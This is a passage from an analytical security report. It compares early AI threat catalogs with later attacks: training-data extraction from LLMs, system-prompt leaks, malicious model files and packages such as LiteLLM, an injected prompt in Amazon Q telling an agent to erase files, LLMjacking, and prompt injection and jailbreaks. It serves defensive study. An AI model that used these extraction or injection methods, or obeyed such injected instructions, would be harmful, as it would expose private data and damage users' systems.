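Microsoft's catalog uses a later attack on face recognition as its example. The attacker picks a person's name, starts from a blank picture, and adjusts the pixels to make the model more confident that the picture shows that person. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that people shown the result could pick that person from a line-up with 95% accuracy.

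The face attack works because each label belongs to one person. If a label covers many people, the method produces something like an average of them, which identifies nobody. An LLM has no label for each person in its training data, so the attack has no obvious confidence score to raise.

LLM products can be vulnerable to an attack closely related to inversion. Applications that search company files often store each passage as a list of numbers called an embedding, which developers sometimes treat as unreadable. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. But an attacker has to get the embeddings first, and someone who has broken into the database will often find the original text stored beside them.

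### Getting a model to recite

An LLM produces text, so an attacker can try to make it repeat its training data word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*:

1. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of text.
2. They ranked the samples with variants of the membership test, looking for text that GPT-2 found suspiciously easy to predict.
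3. They searched the web for 1,800 of the most promising samples and checked the matches against the training data with OpenAI's help.

They confirmed 604 memorized passages, some containing names and contact details. The membership test is weak, but it is useful here because the attacker can check the best candidates and discard the rest.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word endlessly, eventually produced other text, including passages from its training data. Chatbots had seemed safer from this kind of extraction because later training teaches them to answer questions instead of continuing whatever text they are given. The researchers extracted more than 10,000 training passages with about $200 of queries, and gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

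In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested whether they could extract whole books. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, both without a jailbreak. Using a jailbreak, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

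This is strong evidence about copyright but much weaker evidence about privacy. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, so a model is trained on the same sentences many times, while someone's private email might appear once, if at all. Developers have also replaced all four models since, and a newer model may reproduce more or less of its training text than an older one.

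### Five years at "Feasible"

In its July 2026 data file, MITRE rates model extraction Realized but membership inference and inversion only Feasible, although it dates all three entries to May 2021. In October 2023, MITRE added an entry for leakage of sensitive information from an LLM, which it rates Demonstrated. That entry covers training data, connected files and other users' information, so its rating is little evidence about training data leaks alone.

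Motive probably explains most of the difference. A company that distills a leading model may save a lot of money on research. A membership test only suggests whether a record the tester already has was in the training data, which reveals little if the record came from the public web. Authors who suspect that a developer used their books have the best reason to run the test on an LLM, but they aren't attackers. Criminals who want personal data can buy stolen databases, which are complete and don't need checking.

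The attacks are also harder to run on LLM products, because the threshold test needs the probability of every token in the attacker's text and most chat products don't show it.

The ratings may be too low because nobody is in a good position to notice these attacks. A membership test can take a handful of queries, and its victim is a person in the training data, who has no access to the logs. Recitation is also hard to catch, because asking a chatbot to continue a passage is an ordinary request. Distillation is easier to notice because it takes millions of queries and its victim is the AI company, which keeps the logs and has a strong reason to complain.

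Membership inference, inversion and recovery of training text therefore count as not yet realized. The catalogs described the last of these less clearly. NIST's draft defined inversion as reconstructing training data, and the Berryville group listed data extraction as a type of attack, but neither would have led an engineer to ask a model to recite its training text.

### What leaked instead

LLM products have leaked plenty of private information by simpler routes. Most of it was never in the training data.

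Developers' hidden instructions were among the first things to leak. In February 2023, within days of the launch of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the student Kevin Liu got it to reveal its instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. The leak was embarrassing but did little damage. The early catalogs focused on classifiers, which took no such instructions, but ENISA's threat of disclosing a model or its data is broad enough to cover the attack loosely.

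Users' chats leaked through ordinary software faults. In March 2023 a bug in a caching library showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories. The Threat Matrix's Clearview case, which also involved a misconfigured server, was better preparation for such leaks than any entry on membership inference.

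Employees also leaked confidential data with no attacker involved. In spring 2023, Samsung staff sent confidential source code outside the company by pasting it into ChatGPT, and Samsung then banned such tools on its devices. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT ever repeated the code to anyone else.

OWASP groups such cases under sensitive information disclosure, which ranked second and was a risk on which its vote and incident data agreed. According to Infosecurity Magazine, these cases typically begin when users accidentally enter sensitive data. Many of the incidents behind that ranking would therefore not show how well the catalogs predicted attacks. Theft through injected instructions would, but it belongs under prompt injection.

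The distillation campaigns also leaked private data. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic found names, email addresses and company documents in the traffic. One engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company thought the model was Kimi and included working passwords and keys from several other firms.

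## Supply chain compromise, stolen credentials and runaway costs

An attacker can also leave the model alone and go after the software and accounts around it. Microsoft's 2019 list has two entries of this kind: mode 9, on tampered models in public collections, and mode 11, on ordinary bugs in the software a system depends on. Siva Kumar and colleagues supported mode 9 with research on the Model Zoo, a public collection of models for the deep learning framework Caffe. One model's checksum there did not match the one its authors had published. (A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.)

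The researcher in the Threat Matrix's Clearview case did not need any machine learning technique to get into the company's code repository. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the repository held production credentials, keys to storage containing 70,000 video samples, and access tokens for the company's Slack. The maintainers concluded that machine learning systems first need ordinary precautions, such as minimal permissions, multi-factor login and monitoring. But the harm they described was that an intruder with the training data could make the model misclassify, even though someone holding a company's production credentials usually has quicker ways to profit.

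### Why loading a model can run code

A model file has to hold both the parameters and the information a program needs to rebuild the model from them. Many developers have saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the stored object. Some instructions call a function by name, so an attacker can add a call that runs any command on the computer that loads the file.

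The command runs when someone loads the file, before the model receives any prompt. Unlike planting a backdoor in the model's parameters, this attack doesn't require changing them. MITRE notes that such a model may still work as expected, in which case testing its answers would not reveal the attack.

Scanners check model files for dangerous calls, but attackers can evade the scanners. In February 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. The files were broken partway through, and the platform's scanner did not flag them. When Python loads such a file, it carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the malicious code at the start would have run before the error appeared.

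Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing numbers and labels but no executable code. Other formats bundle the parameters with the template that an application uses to build prompts. An attacker who edits that template can insert hidden instructions into every conversation. MITRE added an entry for this technique in July 2026 and rates it Demonstrated.

### Tampered packages, models and tools

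| Date | What the attacker altered or published | What it was meant to do | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A package used by PyTorch's daily test version | Copy keys and personal files | Over 2,300 downloads |
| February 2024 (date found) | Models on Hugging Face | Run code when loaded | About 100 models |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q's coding extension | Make an AI agent erase files and cloud resources | An extension with over 950,000 installations, but no known damage |
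| September 2025 | An unofficial tool server for Postmark | Copy users' email to the attacker | About 1,500 downloads a week |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM | Steal credentials | Over 119,000 downloads |
| October 2026 | LiteLLM | Steal credentials | About 49,000 downloads |

The maintainers of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks, kept a package called torchtriton on their own server. Someone uploaded an impostor with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, and the standard installer gave the PyPI copy priority. Between December 25 and 30, 2022, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux could get the impostor, which copied login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The uploader later claimed to be a researcher and apologized, although proving the flaw did not require taking anyone's keys.

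Intent is also unclear in the Hugging Face case. The security company JFrog found about 100 models with harmful code, including one that would have given an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog thought researchers might have made that one, so the total may include models made without criminal intent.

An attacker exploited a misconfigured build system to add a plain English prompt to the public code of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The prompt told an agent to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. Amazon said a syntax error had stopped it from running. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the failure was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

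Of the four incidents before LiteLLM, the Postmark case is the most clearly malicious. Postmark is a service for sending email from software. A developer with no connection to the company copied the company's code for a tool server, a program that lets agents use an outside service, and published it as postmark-mcp. The first fifteen versions worked normally. In September 2025 the developer added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that found it, estimated that about 300 organizations were using the server. The developer didn't have to fool a model, because the agents were sending the emails their users wanted.

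### LiteLLM, twice in one year

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use more than 100 LLMs through one interface. It is a valuable target because it often runs on computers that hold keys to several AI services. On March 24, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to the compromise five days earlier of Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan for security flaws. The attackers got a PyPI publishing token through Trivy.

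PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports over 119,000 downloads of those versions in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. This seems to be the largest compromise of an AI package in 2026. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an earlier count of 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the service and published a full timeline.

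One victim can account for many downloads, because automated systems often download a package again each time they test a program. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. With 119,000 downloads, that would be about 48 per organization. Ofonagoro also mentions hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines, which is hard to reconcile with the download count unless many pipelines shared saved copies.

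Investigators attribute the March attack to TeamPCP, an extortion group. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the group put malware into hundreds of open-source tools. The malware stole credentials from developers who installed those tools, and the group used the credentials to tamper with tools the developers maintained. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports that the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organizations. That is fewer than Ofonagoro's figure for LiteLLM alone, probably because many organizations with exposed credentials were never broken into.

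Australian police charged the two men in August, but LiteLLM suffered another attack in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to a master key that the company had accidentally put in a public repository in May. Clearview had also left working credentials where a stranger could find them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) explains that LiteLLM removed the file but never revoked the key. An unidentified attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents, took over the project's code repositories and released a malicious version on October 21.

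*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the October malware used Python's startup hooks, files that Python reads whenever it starts. The malware therefore ran even when the user started a Python program that had nothing to do with LiteLLM.

Microsoft's mode 11 would have been poor preparation for either attack. It covers accidental bugs in a library, which are usually fixed by installing updates promptly. In March, people got infected by doing that. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. PyPI now suggests a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores recent releases, for example those less than three days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

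### Selling access to someone else's account

Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the October release went online, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to. The security company Wiz identified this as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the victims with the bill. Another security company, Sysdig, had coined the term in May 2024.

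A typical operation has three steps:

1. The criminals collect cloud logins or API keys from malware, hacked websites or code that developers have published by mistake.
2. They check which models each account can use.
3. They connect the working accounts to a proxy, a server that forwards customers' prompts to the model and returns the answers. Customers pay the criminals and never see the stolen keys.

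Microsoft sued one such group in December 2024. It accused the defendants of using API keys stolen from its customers to get into the Azure OpenAI service, then selling access along with tools for making images the service prohibited, including sexual images of celebrities.

The best-known cost figures are worst-case estimates. In 2024 Sysdig calculated that a victim could lose over $46,000 a day if thieves used Claude 2 up to its limits in every region, and later raised this to over $100,000 for a more expensive model. The security company Permiso recorded a smaller loss when it deliberately exposed a key to its own account. Strangers used the key to run a sexual role-play chatbot, sent more than 75,000 requests in two days and ran up a bill of about $3,500. Companies rarely publish such bills, and cloud providers sometimes waive them, so nobody has a good estimate of the total loss. Martin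 notes that no organization had publicly confirmed a breach from the October release.

### Inputs that waste computation

In LLMjacking, thieves want the model's answers. In a cost attack, the attacker wants only to make the victim's system work hard. *Sponge Examples* (2020), by Ilia Shumailov, Nicolas Papernot and others, studied inputs that do this as efficiently as possible. For text, the problem is

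maximize over x: C(f, x) subject to |x| ≤ n

where C is the energy or time that the model f needs to process x, |x| is the length of the input in characters and n is a limit on that length. Language models are vulnerable because their workload depends on tokens. A string of odd characters breaks into more tokens than ordinary words of the same length, and some inputs also cause very long outputs. The researchers raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200 and slowed Microsoft's translation service by a factor of about 6,000.

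An attacker can waste an LLM's computation without such a search, because anyone can ask for a very long answer. Suppose a developer pays $10 per million output tokens. An ordinary 300-token reply costs 0.3 cents, while a question that makes the model reason for 30,000 tokens costs 30 cents, or 100 times as much. Both count equally toward a limit on the number of requests, so Invicti recommends also limiting tokens and spending.

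In November 2023, OpenAI blamed ChatGPT outages on traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests from many computers. The hacking group Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. MITRE rates denial of service against AI systems as only "Demonstrated", which looks too low if the group's claim is true.

#### Why MITRE and OWASP disagree

MITRE dates its entry on "cost harvesting" to May 2021 and still rated the attack Feasible in July 2026, apparently because it thinks the attack has happened only in research. But in August 2026, OWASP moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth among the risks to LLM applications, which suggests it considers the attack a growing problem.

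Most of the conflict comes from differing definitions. MITRE's definition of cost harvesting excludes what it calls resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing power for their own purposes, so LLMjacking doesn't count, however large the bill. OWASP's 2026 entry, as quoted by Invicti, explicitly includes costs that attackers run up with stolen credentials. The previous edition's entry, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, also covered copying a model through its API, so distillation could count too.

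The two ratings also measure different things. MITRE's reflects the most realistic setting in which an attack has worked, from research to a real incident, while OWASP's mostly reflects practitioners' votes. The practitioners had good reason to worry more in 2026, because reasoning models and agents with many tools can turn one short request into a lot of billable work. MITRE recognized the same change in March 2026, when it added an entry, also rated Feasible, on injected text that sends an agent into endless or pointless tasks.

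MITRE's rating is probably right for its narrower definition. A thief can sell access to a stolen account, but wasting a company's money benefits only a competitor, an extortionist or an enemy. Attacks meant to waste money may also go unrecognized, because the resulting bill can look much like one caused by a badly designed agent.

### Credit for predicting ordinary attacks

Tampered model files count as **named in advance**. Microsoft's mode 9 described malicious code in a shared model, and an engineer who acted on it would have checked where models came from. The advice about checksums was incomplete, because a checksum reveals tampering only if the defender got it from an honest source, and it doesn't help when the attacker published the model.

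Malicious packages are **covered loosely**, because mode 9 is about models and mode 11 is about accidental flaws. LLMjacking is also **covered loosely**. The Clearview case would have led an engineer to protect credentials, but mainly those that gave access to private data or code. A key that could only run a model would have seemed much less important. Flooding a service with requests was **named in advance**, while sponge examples and cost harvesting are **not yet realized**.

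Some of these hits deserve little credit as forecasts. Meteorologists compare a forecast with persistence, the simple rule that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's:

skill = 1 − E / E₀

Here E is the forecast's average error and E₀ is the error from assuming no change. A forecaster who always predicts today's weather for tomorrow has zero skill, even where that is usually right.

ATT&CK, MITRE's general list of hackers' techniques, is a fair baseline for judging the machine learning catalogs. By 2020 it already covered stolen accounts, compromised software suppliers and floods of traffic. It also had an entry on resource hijacking, which described intruders using victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. That entry is closer to LLMjacking than anything in the early machine learning catalogs. The machine learning catalogs therefore predicted these attacks no better than ATT&CK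 did.

The catalogs could still have been useful. An engineer who had never opened ATT&CK might have learned from the Clearview case to start with passwords and permissions. But general security advice leaves out important details. For example, LiteLLM's developers noticed their exposed key in May and deleted the file containing it, but deleting a file does not revoke the key.

Mode 9 deserves more credit because it covered a risk specific to machine learning. An engineer working only from a general security list in 2019 could easily have treated a downloaded model as harmless data.

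## Why the catalogs saw some attacks and missed others

The catalogs named attacks such as model extraction in advance, but they covered jailbreaks and tool abuse only loosely and had almost nothing on indirect prompt injection. They also prominently featured backdoors and membership inference, although nobody has reported a criminal using either on a deployed LLM.

The catalogs may have reflected the priorities of academic research, assumed that a model had one fixed task, overestimated attackers' access and skill, or treated the model separately from the software around it. All four explanations are partly true, but they account for different errors.

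### Summaries of published papers

Siva Kumar and colleagues set out to organize more than 200 papers, and the NIST draft merged earlier surveys. A catalog built this way reflects researchers' choice of topics, and researchers like topics where results are easy to score.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues showed how strongly scoring had shaped the field. They found well over fifty papers on defenses against adversarial examples that followed nearly the same rules, which let the attacker make only a small change to a randomly chosen input. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that people could not notice, but found none. Spammers, for example, write their messages from scratch, and people who pirate boxing matches can crop the video as much as their viewers will tolerate.

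The rules probably lasted because they produced a score that the next paper could beat. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped introduce them as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) give a similar history in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*. Researchers began with bare models, partly because few complete systems were public, and with restricted attackers, expecting to work up to realistic ones. Al-Maliki and colleagues concluded that a decade of work had fulfilled neither hope.

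This history helps explain why membership inference and backdoors were prominent in the catalogs. Both have a clear success rate, and a researcher can test them on a public dataset without access to anyone's product. The history also fits the absence of prompt injection, since the earliest documented report of that attack dates from May 2022.

Reliance on papers can't be the whole cause of the omissions, because the literature contained useful warnings that the catalogs left out. In a paper published 16 months before Microsoft's list, Gilmer and colleagues described an attacker who uses a voicemail or television advertisement to make a home voice assistant unlock a security system or buy something. The attacker controls only outside content, the assistant belongs to somebody else, and the harmful action uses the owner's authority, so the example covers most of indirect injection and tool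 abuse. ENISA and the Berryville group worked from a system's assets or components as well as from papers, and neither named prompt injection.

### A model with one fixed task

An attacker who fools a classifier changes its output but not its task. A spam filter that processes a malicious email still only labels it as spam or not spam. The prompt sets an LLM's task, so an attacker who can add text to the prompt may be able to change the task as well.

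Even the field's critics assumed that models had a fixed task. Gilmer and colleagues assumed that success for the attacker "is synonymous with inducing a labeling error". But they also warned that the framework might be missing something important about a system's security if attackers could reach their goal more easily without such an error, as they later could with prompt injection.

The clearest evidence comes from researchers who wrote about the new models and still missed the attack. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, named GPT in their first sentence. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers 16 months earlier. The ten problems are:

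- six of confidentiality: tracing whether someone's data was used, membership inference, reconstruction of training data, inference of private attributes, and theft of a model's settings or its parameters
- three of integrity: poisoning, backdoors and evasion
- one of availability: inputs or training data that waste computing resources

Jia and colleagues did not list prompt injection. They used "foundation model" and "encoder" interchangeably, and analyzed a new kind of model as a component of an older kind of system. An encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, and developers typically train a separate classifier to sort those numbers into categories. An attacker can't use text to give such a system new instructions, because the classifier can only choose one of its labels.

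The old categories have been slow to change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey published more than three years after Goodside's demonstration, introduces adversarial attacks as imperceptible noise added to an input. A figure in the survey puts prompt injection under "Other Attacks".

The fixed-task assumption explains the weak coverage of jailbreaks and direct injection well. It is a less convincing explanation for the weak coverage of tool abuse, because a system with a fixed task can do serious harm if its output opens a door or moves money. Microsoft also knew that an attacker could change a model's task, since its list included reprogramming.

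### Attackers with too much access and skill

Many academic attacks require the attacker to know the model's parameters, alter a large part of its training data or send it thousands of queries. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined whether companies give outsiders that much access. Between April and July 2023 they surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data, 201 of whom completed the anonymous 43-question survey. They recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online groups, did not pay them, and excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

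They then compared the answers with published reviews of six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference (learning a sensitive property of the training data).

| Attack | What most reviewed papers assumed | Practitioners whose systems matched |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (13 of 16 papers) | Under 10.7% |
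| Backdoor | The attacker alters 10–30% of the training data (20 of 32 papers) | Under 10.7% |
| Evasion without inside knowledge | 100 to 1,000 queries (8 of 11 papers) | 4.8% |
| Model stealing | 100 to 100,000 queries (25 of 40 papers) | 12.2% |

For poisoning and backdoors, the last column is an estimate of how many practitioners took 10–30% of their training data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. The figures for queries show how many practitioners reported a limit in the stated range. Many allowed either no queries (36.5%) or unlimited queries (about 16%), while about 16% allowed fewer than 100.

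Grosse and colleagues concluded that all six attacks were possible at some companies but that researchers were "too generous" to the attacker. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box evasion requires. 34.6% let outsiders send inputs and see outputs, which is enough for black-box evasion. Respondents' knowledge of security had no measurable effect on how much access outsiders had.

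The sample leans toward Europe and North America, and respondents could report only the access they knew about. More importantly, about half of them worked with data with at most 1,000 features per example, so their systems were probably more like credit-scoring models than chatbots.

Academic papers assumed that attackers had too much access to a company's internal systems, but for LLMs they often assumed too little public access. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot, and anyone with a website can publish text that may end up in a model's training data or search results. Only 10 of the 40 model-stealing papers assumed more than 100,000 queries, whereas Anthropic accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges. Souly's poisoning attack worked with 0.00016% of the training tokens, far less than the 10% that the older papers allowed.

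The criticism of how much skill attackers were assumed to have holds up better. Gilmer and colleagues tested a model that reads handwritten digits, protected by a leading defense that had withstood many attempts to fool it with small changes. They drew a line at a random angle across each picture and needed a median of only six tries to cause an error. Later evidence on phishing pages and hand-written jailbreaks also suggests that attackers rarely use optimization.

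The academic surveys made this mistake more than Microsoft and ENISA, which both allowed for unskilled attackers. Overrating attackers' skill also affects which methods an engineer tests more than which attacks a catalog lists. It explains why the evasion entries prepared engineers poorly for role-play prompts, but not why the catalogs omitted indirect injection.

### A model apart from its system

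Researchers often illustrated the danger of adversarial examples with stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, however good the sign reader is. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so it is more useful to ask how the whole car behaves when its sign reader is wrong.

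Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, reached a similar view after attacking deployed systems with millions of users. Most of them worked at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to the code and models. The flaws they found often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next would process data it was not designed for. Making each model more accurate did not fix such flaws. They also judged that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to stop.

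Evtimov and colleagues compared the problem to SQL injection, which websites guard against by stripping certain characters from a form before passing its contents to a database. They wanted machine learning systems to check their inputs similarly. For example, a voice assistant should reject a recorded voice before acting on a command. They admitted that for many systems nobody could define a valid input. Defining one is even harder for an LLM, which has to accept almost any sentence.

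Three months later, Microsoft helped launch the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*. It borrowed ATT&CK's columns but told readers to apply them to the model instead of the company's network, so "persistence" means "persistence in ML subsystem". The matrix acknowledged that such systems sit inside corporate networks but chose this focus to emphasize what was unique about attacking them. That was a reasonable way to teach security analysts something new, but it drew attention away from what an intruder could do to the rest of the company through the model.

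The matrix included ordinary hacking techniques, so its designers gave some thought to the surrounding system. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* quotes Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher who contributed to the matrix, warning that an analysis of only machine learning or only traditional software is incomplete.

We can roughly weigh the explanations by imagining one error corrected at a time. A catalog author in 2021 who had realistic ideas about attackers but still pictured a standalone classifier would have had no reason to think of indirect injection. An author who pictured a standalone model that follows instructions might have found jailbreaks and direct injection, but not a command hidden in someone else's email. To find that attack, an author had to picture both a model that takes instructions from its input and an application that fills the input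 with strangers' text. The assumptions of a fixed task and an isolated model therefore explain the most important misses. The influence of the academic literature better explains why the catalogs gave so much space to attacks that criminals have not used.

### What was visible by the end of 2021

Both ideas were available by then. In May 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 showed that the model could take on a new task from a description and a few examples in its prompt, without further training. Security researchers had described SQL injection publicly in 1998, and an October 2020 TechTalks article on the Threat Matrix cited it as an example of how each new technology brings its own attacks. Nobody seems to have pointed out in print that GPT-3 received its commands and its data through the same channel.

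It's hard to judge how difficult that step was. Preamble and a Twitter user had the idea independently in May 2022, ten days apart, which suggests that people who built on GPT-3 and knew some security could find it. But developers had been using the model for almost two years by then, so although prompt injection was foreseeable, it was less obvious at the time than it looks now.

Two large reports from 2021 took a broader view of LLMs than the catalogs had. One of them, Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, warned that people could apply such models in countless unexpected ways, so a list of current and planned applications would miss some uses. This is a good argument against building a threat list around a few typical products.

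The early catalogs mostly left out the use of AI to harm other people, because their subject was attacks on the AI itself. DeepMind's *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) did describe people using LLMs for disinformation, fraud, malicious code, and surveillance or censorship. It classed all four as "anticipated" risks, whose likelihood needed more study. In each of its examples, the user makes a plain request, such as one for a virus to attack the Panama Canal Authority's computers, and the model complies.

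The Stanford report made that division explicit. It defined misuse as using a model as intended, for instance to write text, but for a harmful purpose. Security covered attackers who exploit vulnerabilities or unintended abilities. Jailbreaks don't fit neatly into either category, because the attacker exploits a weakness to misuse the model. DeepMind's examples showed why developers would want models to refuse some requests, and the security literature showed that people could get around a model's trained behavior. A reader who combined the two in December 2021 could have predicted jailbreaks quite well.

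### Lists, design reviews and scenarios

Most of the catalogs were lists of known attacks. The Berryville group instead reviewed the design of a generic system and asked what could go wrong in each part. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) used scenarios, short stories about plausible future attacks. It considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years.

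| Method | Example | What it identified early | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known attacks | Microsoft's 2019 list | Model extraction and tampered model files | Leaves out attacks that nobody has tried |
| Design review | Berryville's 2020 analysis | The danger of mixing data with commands | Important risks can get lost among dozens of others |
| Scenarios | Brundage and colleagues | Personalized phishing and automated hacking | A vivid story can seem likelier than it is |

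The scenarios were most accurate about what criminals would want from AI. Brundage and colleagues expected software to write personalized phishing messages, chat with ransomware victims, find software flaws and choose profitable targets. They also thought chatbots might eventually impersonate someone in a video call. In early 2024, scammers used deepfaked colleagues on a video call to get about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

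One of their stories resembles the Binance theft in outline. An attacker chooses a brochure for model trains to suit the hobby of the manager of a company's security robot. When the manager opens it, malware steals the manager's password, and whoever buys the password can take control of the robot. The story combines a personal lure, stolen credentials and a company's own AI system. The technical catalogs treated these separately, if they covered them at all.

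Other scenarios have matched real attacks less closely. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. The report describes its scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and gives no probabilities, so it would be unfair to count each one as a prediction. It lists familiar attacks on AI systems, including poisoning, adversarial examples and model extraction, but gives little detail on how an attack on an instruction-following model would work. Defenders can use a scenario to see what an attacker may want, but they still need someone who understands the technology to work out how the attacker would get it.

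Design review should be the best method for that, and the Berryville group's warning about mixed data and commands shows its promise. In 2024 the group adapted its 2020 list of 78 risks to LLMs, and the new list has 81. Poisoned data, poor reproducibility and faulty encoding of data stayed in the top ten in some form. Adversarial examples, which had ranked first, no longer had their own entry in the top ten, while "prompt manipulation" entered at number five. The new top risk was "recursive pollution", in which one model's mistakes end up in the training data of later models.

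Many of the risks carried over, which partly supports McGraw and colleagues' claim that their generic risks would apply to any specific system. But an engineer who used the 2020 ranking for an LLM would have started with the wrong input attack. The revision also came about 20 months after Preamble's email, so it shows that a design review can incorporate a new attack after others have found it, but not that the reviewers would have found it on their own.

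The three methods have complementary strengths, and a team in 2021 could have combined them with little effort. It could have taken a criminal's goal from a scenario, traced each path through the application that might lead to it, and checked the details against a list of known attacks. For an email assistant, the goal might be to steal a private file. Tracing the paths would have led the team to ask who can add text to the model's input and what the model can send out.

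### The case for an inventory

Most of the catalogs were presented as inventories rather than forecasts, which is a defensible choice. Evtimov and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to predict every way in which real inputs would differ from a model's training data. They proposed a shared public database of failures, like the CVE register of software flaws, so that each company could learn from attacks on the others. The Threat Matrix's case studies were a small version of such a database, and its maintainers asked readers to send in missing techniques and planned a public workshop to improve the matrix.

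An inventory can also be useful even if it adds an attack only after the first case, because most victims come later. For them, it matters how quickly the maintainers add an attack once someone has reported it, and here the record is mixed. The ATLAS entry on prompt injection came more than a year after the attack on the recruitment startup's bot, but about 20 months before Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak.
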